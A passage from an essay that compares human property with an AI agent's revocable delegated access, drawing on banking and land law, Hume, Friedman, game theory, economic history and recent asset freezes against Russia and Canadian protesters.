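2. These rights give the owner control only while enough other people respect them, or while officials and intermediaries make them do so.
3. Those people could stop, or could begin to respect somebody else's claim to the same thing.
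4. If they did, the owner's control would end, and any act that ends a holder's control is a revocation.
5. Other people can therefore revoke any human holding, just as they can revoke an AI system's delegated access.
6. So human property and delegated access differ only in how easily others can revoke them.

In the third premise, "could" refers to ability, not legal power. Otherwise the premise would be false of many of the parties owners depend on, including the woman's bank.

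The conclusion that human property and an AI system's delegated access differ only in degree needs a further premise, that nothing except revocability separates them. A marriage and a hotel booking can both end early, but few people would say that they differ only in how easily they end. Someone who thinks ownership differs in kind can point to a depositor's claim against her bank, which survives even if the bank deletes her account entry. One can reply that this claim helps her only if a court will act on it and the bank will obey the court. On that view, the claim amounts to a good chance of getting her control back, and chances come in degrees. This reply works for control, but it doesn't remove the moral or legal difference between a depositor whose bank has cheated her and an AI agent whose credential she has cancelled, since only the depositor has been wronged.

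The second premise also has exceptions. Hale noted that workers have an actual power to withhold their labour, which the law neither creates nor destroys. A dentist's skill doesn't depend on a registry, although a state can forbid her to practise. Tinned food in a cellar is a partial exception, because whoever is in the house can eat it unless someone stronger takes it. The argument is therefore strongest for wealth that consists of records and promises.

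### Who keeps the records

Most wealth in rich countries is of that sort, including the woman's bank balance, shares and house. In the Federal Reserve's accounts, financial assets such as deposits, shares and pension claims make up roughly two thirds of what American households own, and housing makes up most of the rest.

In *Foley v Hill* (1848), the House of Lords settled for England that a bank balance such as her $20,000 is a debt, and that the banker does not hold the customer's money as an agent or trustee. American law generally treats ordinary deposits the same way. Alexi's *The law of banking and larceny* quotes a later English court's remark that "the only person who has money in a bank is a banker". Prosecutors in that case had brought a charge of stealing an employer's money because the bank had debited the employer's account. The court found no larceny because nobody had taken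 and carried away anything that belonged to the employer. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief can now steal a debt.

The bank keeps the only ledger that counts from day to day, and its staff, or an intruder who breaks into its computers, can alter it. The bank also carries out the woman's payments. In *Westminster Bank Ltd v Hilton* (1926), Lord Atkinson described a bank as generally its customer's debtor, but as the customer's agent when it pays the customer's cheques. So she is the principal of both her bank and her AI agent.

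If a bank's ledger is wrong, the depositor can produce old statements, complain to a regulator and sue for the debt. Under Regulation E, a bank that takes more than ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic transfer must generally credit her the sum provisionally until it finishes. If the bank fails, federal insurance covers up to $250,000. These protections are strong, but each requires another institution to act.

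Her shares depend on a chain of records. The company's register probably lists Cede & Co. instead of her. Cede & Co. is the nominee of the Depository Trust Company, a central depository in New York that holds most American listed shares for banks and brokers. The depository's ledger shows how many shares her broker has, and the broker's ledger shows how many of those are hers. Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted, she has a "security entitlement", which combines rights against the broker with a proportionate interest in the shares it holds for customers.

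The broker could debit her account by mistake or sell shares it should have kept. The depository could change the broker's balance without knowing whose shares were affected. If the broker transfers her shares without her authority, it must restore them, but she usually cannot recover them from a buyer who paid for them and did not collude with the broker. If the broker fails, its customers can generally claim the pool of shares before its ordinary creditors, and an industry fund covers shortfalls of up to $500,000 per customer.

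In *The Disintegration of Property* (1980), the legal scholar Thomas Grey imagines an owner who is free to leave his land idle and who then puts it in trust. The trust divides the bundle of rights he held as owner. The more ways there are to divide ownership, the more intermediate holdings there can be between full ownership and bare permission, which favours the view that human property and an AI system's delegated access differ only in degree.

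Ownership of the house depends less on its record. In most of the United States, a county office keeps copies of deeds as evidence of title, but recording a deed does not create title. A clerk might misfile the woman's deed, or a fraudster might record a forged one. A forged deed transfers nothing, even to an honest buyer, so she can ask a court to declare that the house is still hers. In England and Wales, registration itself confers title, so the person HM Land Registry has entered as owner is the legal owner, even if the entry rests on a forgery, until the registry or a court corrects it. The registry compensates people who lose by such mistakes, subject to some conditions.

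Under either system, she can go on living in the house during the dispute, though she will struggle to sell it or borrow against it. A false entry at the bank stops her spending at once. Her bank balance is therefore closer to the AI agent's access than to her house in how easily someone else can interrupt its use. It differs from the agent's access in that the bank must correct a wrongful debit.

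### Whether the state is a principal

A critic may object that the argument confuses being subject to state power with holding something only with a principal's permission. The AI agent spends money to serve the woman's purposes, but she does not live in her house to serve the government's purposes, and the government may not evict her merely because it has changed its mind.

Murphy and Nagel anticipated a version of this objection. They admit, in a passage quoted by a hostile review in Mises Review, that their theory can sound as if the whole social product belonged to the government and after-tax income were "a kind of dole". They answer that people do not own each other, but that this fact belongs in an argument over what form property rights should take. In *Myth of Ownership / Myth of Government*, the law professor Schoenblum (2003) reads them as making the government the true owner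 of all wealth. He objects that this credits the government with everything that law and individual effort produce together, even though without individual contributions "there would be nothing for law to protect".

Schoenblum's objection is a good one against anyone who holds that the government owns everything. Wendt finds a stronger argument in the book, that citizens have no entitlements before the conventions of property exist. If that is right, the government should have none either. The treasury's bank account and the public forests are also held under those conventions, and the government has no prior title that would let it grant the woman permission to use her house.

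In some respects the owner is the one who gives the orders. Hale counted "the power to call on the government to lock up certain pieces of land" among the weapons people use to bargain over income. Cohen had presented property and political sovereignty as two forms of government. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, Merrill accepts this but denies that more of one always means less of the other. Someone who favours strong property rights against strangers will want a lot of help from the state.

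The objection is therefore sound for a house in a country whose government keeps to its own rules, but it depends on those rules. Bentham distinguished a regular deduction, which an owner expects and can plan for, from an attack, which is a shock and follows no fixed principle. The same sum can be taken in either way, but only an attack frightens other owners and discourages them from working. His example of a state with much weaker limits was Turkey, where he said the Sultan took the entire fortune of any official who died in office, and the children fell "at once from opulence to misery". Bentham despised the Ottoman government, so he is not a neutral witness. But if his description is accurate, such an official could not count on passing on anything he had, and in that respect he held his fortune only with the Sultan's permission. As the limits on a state weaken, ownership can therefore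 become close to delegated access, which is evidence that the two differ in degree.

### Who enforces the enforcers

The argument may also prove too much. If property is insecure because it depends on enforcement, the enforcers are insecure too, because they depend on obedience. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", since the governed always have force on their side. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who controlled them, by their opinion.

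Fear alone cannot explain why people obey a ruler. One man can physically overpower only a few others, so a subject who fears a tyrant really fears the people who would carry out the tyrant's orders. Each of them needs a reason to obey, and if that reason is also fear, it is fear of still other people. Hume concluded that fear, like self-interest and affection, adds to authority only where some opinion already supports it.

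Every act of revocation also depends on others. A judge can take the woman's house only if officers enforce the order, and she can cancel her agent's credential only if the bank's staff and computers stop accepting it. Owners, governments, banks and AI companies all depend on others, so this dependence cannot by itself show that human property is weak. If it could, it would also show that the state that might confiscate the property is weak. It is more useful to ask how likely the relevant people are to withdraw their cooperation, and whether they would all do so together.

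Hume's account also gives a reason to expect them to cooperate with owners. He thought governments rest on the opinions that government is useful, that these rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. If he was right about property, a government that seized houses at random would weaken an opinion it depends on. Bentham likewise thought that a legislator inherits a mass of expectations, founded on old laws and customs, which "constantly restrain him". He advised setting a distant date for any law contrary to them, so that a new generation could grow up expecting it. The woman can cancel her agent's credential this afternoon without upsetting anyone's expectations, except perhaps those of a shop waiting for an order.

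### Claims that come before the state

John Locke (1632–1704), unlike Bentham, held that property comes before government. In a state of nature, people acquire things by mixing their labour with them. Wendt gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who on this view owns the canoe he builds on his island, although there is no court to recognise his claim. The most radical writers in this tradition, such as Murray Rothbard, conclude that taxation is theft. Wendt takes a middle position. He holds that conventions, including tax laws, partly determine what people are morally entitled to, but that the moral reasons for having property limit those conventions, so excessive taxation still infringes people's entitlements.

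Locke's theory concerns whether a taking is just, and a natural right to a thing does not prevent others from taking it. If a stronger man lands on Crusoe's island and paddles off in his canoe, the man has wronged Crusoe, but Crusoe has still lost the canoe.

However, officials' belief in natural rights can make property harder to revoke, whether or not Locke's theory is true. A judge who thinks the woman's claim to her house is older than the state may refuse to sign an order that a judge who agrees with Bentham would sign. Such beliefs are part of what Hume meant by "opinion of right".

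Immanuel Kant is harder to place. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he allowed that people can possess things "provisionally" in a state of nature, in anticipation of a civil order, and scholars disagree about how much of a right this is. But he thought that one person's declaration cannot bind everyone else, and that nobody has to respect other people's things without assurance that they will respect his. Only public law backed by power, he argued, can give that assurance, so "a thing can be externally yours or mine only in a civil society" (quoted in Wolff 2011). He concluded that anyone who claims a thing may compel those who dispute the claim to join a civil society with him.

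Kant agrees with Bentham that secure property needs public enforcement, but they differ over what the state does when it enforces a claim. For Bentham, the state creates the right, while for Kant it makes conclusive a claim that people could already make provisionally. This difference affects how a state ought to treat property that people held before the state existed, but it doesn't give owners a way to keep that property without the state.

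The argument from enforcement establishes that other people can revoke human property, sometimes merely by failing to act, and neither philosopher refutes this. But it does not follow that human property is as revocable as an AI system's access. The woman can end her agent's access by herself, whereas anyone who wants to take her house ordinarily needs a judge and officers to cooperate, and she can contest the order before the officers arrive.

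## What keeps human property in place

Two or three police officers could take the woman's house for themselves, and she could not fight them off, yet in most countries officers rarely try. On a third view of property, this is because a holding lasts, whatever the law calls it, as long as anyone who took it would lose more than they gained. Guive Assadi has applied this view to an economy run by AI systems. The view makes it possible to compare title with delegated access without first settling whether they differ in kind.

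*A Positive Account of Rights*, David Friedman's 2010 essay in Cato Unbound, describes how people behave rather than how they ought to behave. It distinguishes three senses in which someone may have a right not to be killed. A normative right means that killing him would be wrong, and a legal right means that it would be against the law. A positive right means that the consequences for the killer would be bad enough that he probably won't do it. In this last sense, a homeowner has a right to her house if anyone who took it could expect to regret it.

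### Hume and the two rowers

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume asked why people leave one another's goods alone. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of another person's mind. An attacker can destroy the advantages of someone's body but cannot use them himself. Possessions are more exposed, because they can change hands without damage and there are never enough of them for everybody.

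Hume's remedy is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because he expects the others to follow it. One man leaves his neighbour's goods alone as long as the neighbour does the same, and each can see that the other has an interest in the arrangement. They don't need to promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without having made a promise. The rule about possessions develops slowly, as people experience the trouble that breaking it causes. Hume thought that languages and the use of gold as money developed in the same way.

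Hume thought people respect property mainly out of self-interest, because they acquire more by keeping society going than by grabbing what they can. He thought their goodwill towards strangers was too weak to restrain their desire for gain. Property rules would be useless if goods were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared for others as much as for themselves.

The argument has a gap, because a thief who is never caught gains from other people's honesty and from his own theft. Hume discussed such a "sensible knave" in a later book, the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), and admitted that a man who felt no reluctance to cheat would be hard to answer. He also wrote there that people would owe no justice, strictly speaking, to rational creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. So the convention protects a holder only if somebody can punish anyone who takes the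 property.

### Lines that people will fight over

Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) explains how a weaker party can keep its property. Suppose two farmers live where there are no courts or police. Each can raid the other, and both would gain by agreeing who owns what, but nobody would enforce the agreement.

Friedman's solution relies on Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. Suppose two people will win a reward if they separately pick the same number from a list. Mathematicians will probably choose 2, the only even prime, and other people may choose 100. A stream between the two farms stands out as a boundary in the same way.

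Now the stronger farmer demands a small yearly tribute. Giving it would hurt the weaker farmer less than fighting, but once he has given something, there is no obvious limit to what his neighbour can demand next. He therefore has good reason to refuse, and his neighbour can believe he means it. An agreement also becomes a line of this kind. If one farmer cuts down a tree for the other in return for a bushel of apples and the other won't hand them over, the first farmer's threat to cut down the orchard is more believable than before the deal.

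Friedman uses the same reasoning to explain obedience to officials. He regards the tax collector as morally equivalent to a thief, but pays one and fights the other because of what he expects other people to fight for. He would go quietly with a policeman who arrested him, even for a crime he had not committed, but would resist if the same policeman tried to rob his house. Officers who took the woman's house for themselves would cross a line that their colleagues and her neighbours all recognise. In a later restatement, Friedman compares owners to territorial birds and fish, which will risk more in a fight than what is immediately at stake is worth. He gives the Falklands war of 1982 as an example from international politics, since it cost Britain far more than he thought the islands were worth.

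Schelling points are easy to identify afterwards but much harder to predict. Friedman cited China's long toleration of British rule in Hong Kong as a case of respect for property without law or morality behind it. Three years later, Britain handed over the whole colony. The end of its lease on the New Territories turned out to matter more than the permanent title to Hong Kong Island and Kowloon that it held under earlier treaties.

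Conventions of this sort also protect some things better than others. Friedman draws on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's research on nineteenth-century whalers, who had working rules for a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in. Any two captains could gain from such a rule, but a limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly everyone kept to it. No such limit arose, so the whalers hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

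### Barzel's two kinds of property right

The economist Yoram Barzel distinguished legal rights from economic rights in the second edition of *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (1997). A legal right is what the state assigns to a person. An economic right is a person's expected ability to use or exchange an asset. A thief has no legal right to a stolen car, but he has an economic right to it insofar as he can drive, hide and sell it.

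Economic rights come in degrees, and people can strengthen them through effort. The woman's title stays the same during a wave of burglaries, but her economic right to what is in the house shrinks. She can restore part of it with better locks. Spending $500 to protect something worth $100 would not pay, though, so owners always leave some of what they have where others could take it.

Barzel's economic right is more useful than the legal right for measuring revocability. It is close to what the formula V = y / (r + h(1 − c)) values, since title affects V only by changing the chance of loss (h) or the share repaid (c). Lawyers still have reason to dislike the term, because calling the thief's hold on the car a right hides the fact that the owner may demand it back. In *The Meaning of Property Rights*, Cole and Grossman (2002) complain that economists cause confusion by defining property rights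 inconsistently, sometimes in ways that depart from what judges and legal scholars mean.

### The hawk-dove game

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a game now called hawk-dove to study why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. The game shows when a rule of respecting possession can survive with nobody to enforce it.

Two players of equal strength both want a prize worth 4. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury worth −6. A fight is therefore worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 to each of them. If only one fights, that player takes the prize and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, each gets 2 on average.

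Suppose one player already holds the prize when the other arrives, and each player is the holder half the time. Some players follow the rule "fight if you hold it, yield if you do not". The table gives each player's average result.

| Player | Against a constant fighter | Against a constant yielder | Against a rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fighter | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Constant yielder | 0 | 2 | 1 |
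| Rule-follower | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Two rule-followers never fight. Each gets 4 as the holder and nothing as the newcomer, for an average of 2. A constant fighter who meets a rule-follower also gets 4 as the holder, but as the newcomer he starts a fight worth −1, so he averages 1.5. A constant yielder gets 2 as the holder, because the rule-follower doesn't fight him for the prize, and nothing as the newcomer, for an average of 1. So when nearly everyone follows the rule, a person who switches to always fighting or always yielding does worse.

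The rule also makes the group much better off. Without it, a population of fighters and yielders settles at the mix where both types do equally well. With these numbers, that mix is two-thirds fighters, and the average result is 0.67 per meeting, a third of what rule-followers get.

If the prize rises to 8 and the loss from injury stays at 6, a fight yields an average of ½ × 8 − ½ × 6 = 1. The constant fighter now gets 8 as the holder and 1 as the newcomer, an average of 4.5, while rule-followers average 4 against each other. More players therefore take up fighting, and the rule collapses. In general, the rule survives only if the prize is worth less than the loss from injury.

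The arithmetic does not explain why the holder should keep the thing. It would also support a rule that newcomers fight and holders yield, though every holder would then lose the thing to the next arrival. The rule favoring holders probably prevails because possession is easy to see and holders often have a practical advantage. Friedman uses "natural property" for things that one person can control more easily than anyone else, such as a person's own body or a gun whose hiding place only its owner knows.

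The assumption that both sides are equally strong matters more. A newcomer who wins with probability p can expect 4p − 6(1 − p) from a fight over the smaller prize, which is positive once p exceeds 0.6. The holder does better to give way to such an opponent. The game therefore explains why neighbours of similar strength leave each other's houses alone, but not why a much stronger government does.

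### Experiments on possession

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (2011), DeScioli and Wilson tested whether people adopt such a rule by themselves. Participants steered avatars through a virtual landscape, where they could gather or fight over electronic food items worth cash. In the working-paper version, *Mine and Thine* (2010), ten participants shared each landscape. The experimenters spread the food evenly in one condition and clustered it in patches in the other.

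The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a dispute in the patchy condition, but not in the even condition, where costly fights were rare. When food is everywhere, a newcomer can go elsewhere, so nobody needs a rule about who was there first. The difference between the conditions fits Hume's claim that people learn the rule from the trouble of doing without it.

First arrivals were more likely to win, but not certain to. The participants had grown up with property, so they may have brought the convention into the laboratory. Children seem to acquire it early. *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property* reports that they recognise other people's claims by who already has a thing, well before they know about money or markets.

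Other experiments suggest that the convention also depends on the parties' relative strength and civil-mindedness. In *Territory in the State of Nature*, equally strong players chose ranges that overlapped less than the model predicted, while weaker players more often chose ranges inside a stronger player's territory. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) used a whaling game to test whether property arises from custom without a state. Groups given different kinds of prey developed different rules of capture only if the participants were also civil-minded, which is another quality a taker may lack.

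### Why a ruler would hold back

A state can win almost any fight with one of its subjects, so something other than the subject's resistance must restrain it. One possible restraint is reputation. A king who does not repay his lenders may be unable to borrow again.

Reputation fails to protect lenders when a ruler is most tempted to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a king owes 100 and that being able to borrow in future is worth 10 a year to him. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent, that ability is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200, so he repays. In a war he may not survive, he might discount the future at 20 per cent. The ability is then worth only 10 / 0.20 = 50, so he defaults.

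In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that institutions can restrain a ruler in those circumstances. This requires what they call a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the person who made it cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so. They study England before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

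The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, were poor and unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They had to wait until 1628 for repayment. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Owners could not rely on the courts either, since the king paid the judges and dismissed some who ruled against him.

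After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and many landowners and other wealthy men sat in Parliament. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. Lenders to the government founded the Bank of England in 1694. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts, and a default would have made it harder for the government to draw on its current loans. Two kings had also lost their thrones within forty years, which gave their successors another reason to be cautious.

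North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not become as greedy as the kings because taking property after 1688 required the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts, and because the royal machinery for imposing such measures had not survived the 1640s.

Between 1688 and 1697, government debt rose from about £1 million (2 or 3 per cent of national income) to £16.7 million (about 40 per cent). The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to about 6 per cent in 1697 and 3 per cent in 1731. North and Weingast take the increase in lending at lower rates as evidence that lenders now trusted the government.

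### The dispute over 1688

Later research has weakened this account. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. The political scientist David Stasavage argues that the government's credibility depended on which party controlled Parliament.

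Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's evidence that neither the Civil War nor the Revolution of 1688 affected land prices or returns on farmland. If investors had thought their land unsafe under the Stuarts, its price should have risen once it became safe. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, likewise conclude that property did not suddenly become secure in 1688.

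In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) defends the Revolution's importance on narrower grounds. Lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less, or for shorter periods, because a higher interest rate would only give him more reason to default. The amount of long-term lending is therefore better evidence of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and £29.6 million of it by 1715.

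Cox also identifies a different mechanism, Parliament's new practice of granting taxes for short periods so that a king who misused the money would soon have to ask for more. The revenue that Parliament could allow to lapse had a present value of about 7 per cent of the Crown's yearly income under James II and 69 per cent under William and Mary.

Cox's version fits the evidence better. Parliament's control of taxes made the Crown a trustworthy borrower. But English landowners seem to have been fairly secure even under kings who cheated their lenders, so their security must have had other sources.

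### Owners who are hard to replace

Property can be secure partly because it has many owners. Henry VIII dissolved England's monasteries in the 1530s and sold most of their land. His Catholic daughter Mary I, who came to the throne in 1553, wanted to restore the old Church but could not return its estates. As Koyama explains, a great many buyers now held good legal title to the land, and she would have had to take it from all of them. She obtained a guarantee from the Pope that they could keep it. The buyers still feared that a later Pope might withdraw the guarantee, and opposition to Mary's religious policy was stronger in places where the monasteries had held more land.

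Owners' skill may also have made property secure. Rajan and Zingales (2003), in *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights*, doubt that constitutional limits explain much, because a government strong enough to take property is often strong enough to change the rules. They argue that property is safest when its owner manages it much better than anyone else could. A government that seizes a well-run farm gets the land but not the farmer's knowledge of how to run it, and collects less tax afterwards. Such property is close to Hume's advantages of the body, which are of no use to an attacker.

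Rajan and Zingales call their argument speculation from history, and it implies that some owners are much better protected than others. An owner who merely collects an income is easy to replace. Anyone could spend the woman's $20,000 or receive the dividends on her shares without having her skill.

Being useful protects an owner's property only until the taker finds a substitute. The Knights Templar, a military order that became bankers to much of Europe, were both skilled and well armed, and King John kept the English crown jewels in their London house. In 1307 Philip IV of France had their leaders arrested and tortured, and he took over their treasury. North and Weingast help explain the timing by noting that medieval kings mostly repaid their debts but turned on their lenders when a second, more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews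 after Italian merchants had begun lending on a larger scale, and Philip attacked the Templars in similar circumstances.

Castles helped the barons force King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, although they did not save the Templars. No baron had reason to rebel alone. Koyama and colleagues found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt if rebels in his family network held more castles. Huang (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model in which a strong government and the rule of law coexist only where ordinary people can defend themselves collectively.

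### Protection for some owners in Mexico

A ruler who cannot make a believable promise to everybody may still be able to make one to a few people. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer ask how Mexico's economy grew between 1876 and 1929, under the dictator Porfirio Díaz and then through a revolution, even though no parliament or court could bind the government.

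They argue that the government protected selected owners and gave powerful third parties a share of the profits. Under Díaz, the law made it hard to open a bank, and those with permission earned high returns. They lent to the government and put leading politicians on their boards. If Díaz had robbed the banks, he would also have robbed the men whose support he needed. By 1910 Mexico had only 42 banks, and two of them held about 60 per cent of all bank assets. People without such connections had no comparable protection, and many villages lost communal land to neighbouring estates.

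The revolution showed how much this protection depended on the alliance behind it. Díaz lost power in 1911, and in 1916 the government of Venustiano Carranza, which needed money for its army, seized the banks' reserves of gold and silver. The foreign oil companies did much better, and their output boomed during the fighting, because every faction wanted the taxes and none could run the wells without them. Their protection lasted until Mexico expropriated them in 1938.

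The favoured bankers had title to their property, and for three decades it was very secure. But like an agent with delegated access, they kept what they had only while they were useful to particular people. So some owners' safety is weak evidence that property in their country is safe in general.

### What a title adds to possession

If the difficulty and risk of taking a holding protect it, a paper title should matter only insofar as it adds to them. Two studies of squatters' settlements allow an estimate of a title's effect, because in both places some families received a title to land they already occupied and others did not.

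Peru issued titles to more than 1.2 million urban households between 1996 and 2003. In *Entitled to Work* (2007), the economist Erica Field compared neighbourhoods that the programme had reached with those still waiting for it, and families who had lacked titles with families who already had them. Families without titles tended to keep someone at home to guard the property, and a title partly removed the need to do so. In a working-paper version of the study, Field estimated that a title increased a household's hours of work by 17 per cent, and reduced the chance that a family worked inside its home by 47 per cent and the chance of child labour by 28 per cent.

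The study of Buenos Aires comes closer to an experiment. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of the city. In 1984 the legislature of the Province of Buenos Aires passed a law to expropriate the land and transfer it to them. Some of the original owners accepted the compensation, and the families on their plots received titles. Other owners went to court for more, and the families on those plots had to wait. The families had not known in 1981 which owners would sue, so who got a title was largely a matter of luck.

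Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky surveyed the families in 2003 and 2007 and reported the results in *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010). Titled families scored 37 per cent higher on an index of housing quality. Their households averaged 5.1 people, compared with 6.1 for untitled families, and their children had about 0.7 more years of schooling. Titles had little effect on borrowing, although the economist Hernando de Soto had argued that they would let the poor use their homes as collateral.

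The untitled families were still there after more than twenty years, which shows that possession without title can last when many people hold neighbouring plots and the government does not want to evict them. Title still changed how families lived. If a holding yields 100 a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a title that cuts the yearly chance of an uncompensated loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the holding's value from 1,000 to 1,667. That increase gives a family good reason to improve the house, for example by replacing a tin roof.

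### The supports of a holding

Owners in a democracy can also protect themselves by voting, since a government that seizes houses will lose the votes of people who own them. This works best for property that many voters own. A rich minority cannot rely on it, because a majority may vote to take what the minority owns.

Owners who can move their wealth abroad have another kind of influence over their government. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu credited medieval Jewish merchants with inventing the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place. It let them move wealth out of a ruler's reach, and Montesquieu thought rulers had become more moderate as a result. But owners cannot take a house abroad, and a government can stop them from sending their money there.

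Spreading assets across countries makes an owner less likely to lose everything. Suppose she keeps a quarter of her wealth in each of four countries, and each country has a 2 per cent chance of seizing the share held there in a given year. If the risks are independent, her chance of losing everything that year is about one in six million. But her chance of losing at least a quarter is almost 8 per cent, and her expected loss is still 2 per cent, the same as if she kept everything in one country. The benefit disappears if the four governments act together.

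These are the main supports, with the conditions under which each gives way:

| Support | What a taker stands to lose | When it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual expectation | The cooperation of people who fear they will be next | People no longer agree where the lines are, or the prize exceeds the cost of a fight |
| Constitutional limits | Time, tax revenue or office, because other bodies can refuse consent | One person or party controls all the bodies |
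| Need for the owner's work or taxes | Future output and revenue | The taker finds a substitute |
| Votes | The next election | The owners are few or unpopular |
| Force | Lives and money in a fight | The taker is much stronger, or the owners cannot combine |
| Exit | Wealth that leaves before the taker can reach it | The asset cannot move, or the borders close |
| Assets in several countries | Little, but most of the wealth stays out of reach | The countries act together |

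The woman's house and her savings are protected in different ways. The house cannot be moved and would be useful to almost anyone, but millions of other homeowners vote and would see its seizure as a threat to themselves. She can send her $20,000 abroad in a day if the bank agrees. While the money stays in the account, someone else could take and spend it without her skill or presence if the bank cooperated.

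## How easily human property is frozen or taken in practice

Banks and depositories nearly always cooperate when a government orders them to stop a customer's payments. In February 2022 Canada ordered its banks to freeze the accounts of people at a protest, and the freeze lasted nine days. Within two weeks of the order, Canada had also joined the European Union and the rest of the G7 in freezing the reserves of Russia's central bank. That freeze has lasted almost five years, and Russia still has title to the reserves.

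### Russia's reserves

The EU banned dealings with the Bank of Russia on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), the EU and the G7 froze about €260 billion. About €210 billion of that is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that holds securities for banks and central banks. Euroclear stopped carrying out its customer's instructions, and Russia lost the use of roughly half its reserves without any government having to send anyone into the country.

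At first any one EU country could have ended the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves, because all 27 had to agree to renew it every six months, as SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies, explains. NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025) names Hungary and Slovakia as the governments that might have refused. On 12 December 2025 the EU removed that risk by using a treaty article that requires only a qualified majority. The resulting *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the reserves until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) calls the freeze effectively permanent. It also argues that the Council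 of the European Union exceeded its powers, because the treaty article covers economic difficulties and the measure is really foreign policy.

The regulation says that it does not affect Russia's ownership of its claims, but it treats the income differently. As the central bank's bonds mature, cash builds up at Euroclear, and the regulation says that these balances "do not belong to the Central Bank of Russia". Euroclear invests the cash and earned €3.6 billion from the frozen assets, according to Moskva 24's October report, *Euroclear Earned €3.6 Billion from Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). Some of the proceeds have gone to support Ukraine.

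An owner whose money is frozen and later returned without interest loses part of its value. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the loss is 22 per cent after five years and 62 per cent after twenty. A long freeze therefore costs an owner nearly as much as expropriation, even though the owner keeps title.

Russia has few remedies in Europe. While the regulation is in force, nobody in the EU may compensate Russia for the freeze or enforce a judgment about it that Russia wins outside the EU. Russia can still ask a court to review whether the refusal to pay is lawful. The Bank of Russia is claiming about €200 billion from Euroclear, and on 17 September 2026 it challenged an EU rule that obstructs the claim, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). Gertsen's Russian-language article *Central Bank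 Challenges EU Limits on Recognising Russian Court Rulings* (2026) adds that the rule dates from July and allows a ban on Russians seeking recognition of Russian judgments.

Private Russian owners have done better. Gertsen also reports that Belgium's Council of State annulled a refusal to release BCS Bank's assets, because the Belgian Treasury had delegated the decision unlawfully. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, Bank of Russia governor Elvira Nabiullina said that Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad. One method was substitute bonds, which Russian borrowers issue at home to replace foreign bonds whose payments no longer arrive. If she is right, many of these investors were repaid without anyone lifting the freeze. But she has an interest in saying so, and Xinhua gives no figures.

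The freeze has also cost European companies. The Council of the European Union complains that Russia has confiscated EU investors' assets or forced them to sell, and that a Russian decree of September 2025 speeds up the sale of seized assets. Expropriating the reserves could cost much more. Moskva 24's *Euroclear Head Urbain Warns of Bankruptcy Risk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Euroclear's head, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over about €185 billion, more than 80 per cent of the company's balance sheet, might bankrupt it. When EU leaders agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine €90 billion, they borrowed the money on the markets and left the reserves frozen. These governments froze the reserves in four days but have still not expropriated them after almost five years.

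### Nine days in Canada

Canada declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, after protesters blocked border crossings and hundreds of vehicles converged on Ottawa. An order issued the next day told banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the illegal blockades. The banks did not need a court's permission, and customers could not sue them for complying. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) says the police gave banks the names of "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and of vehicle owners and drivers who refused to leave, but did not give them a list of donors.

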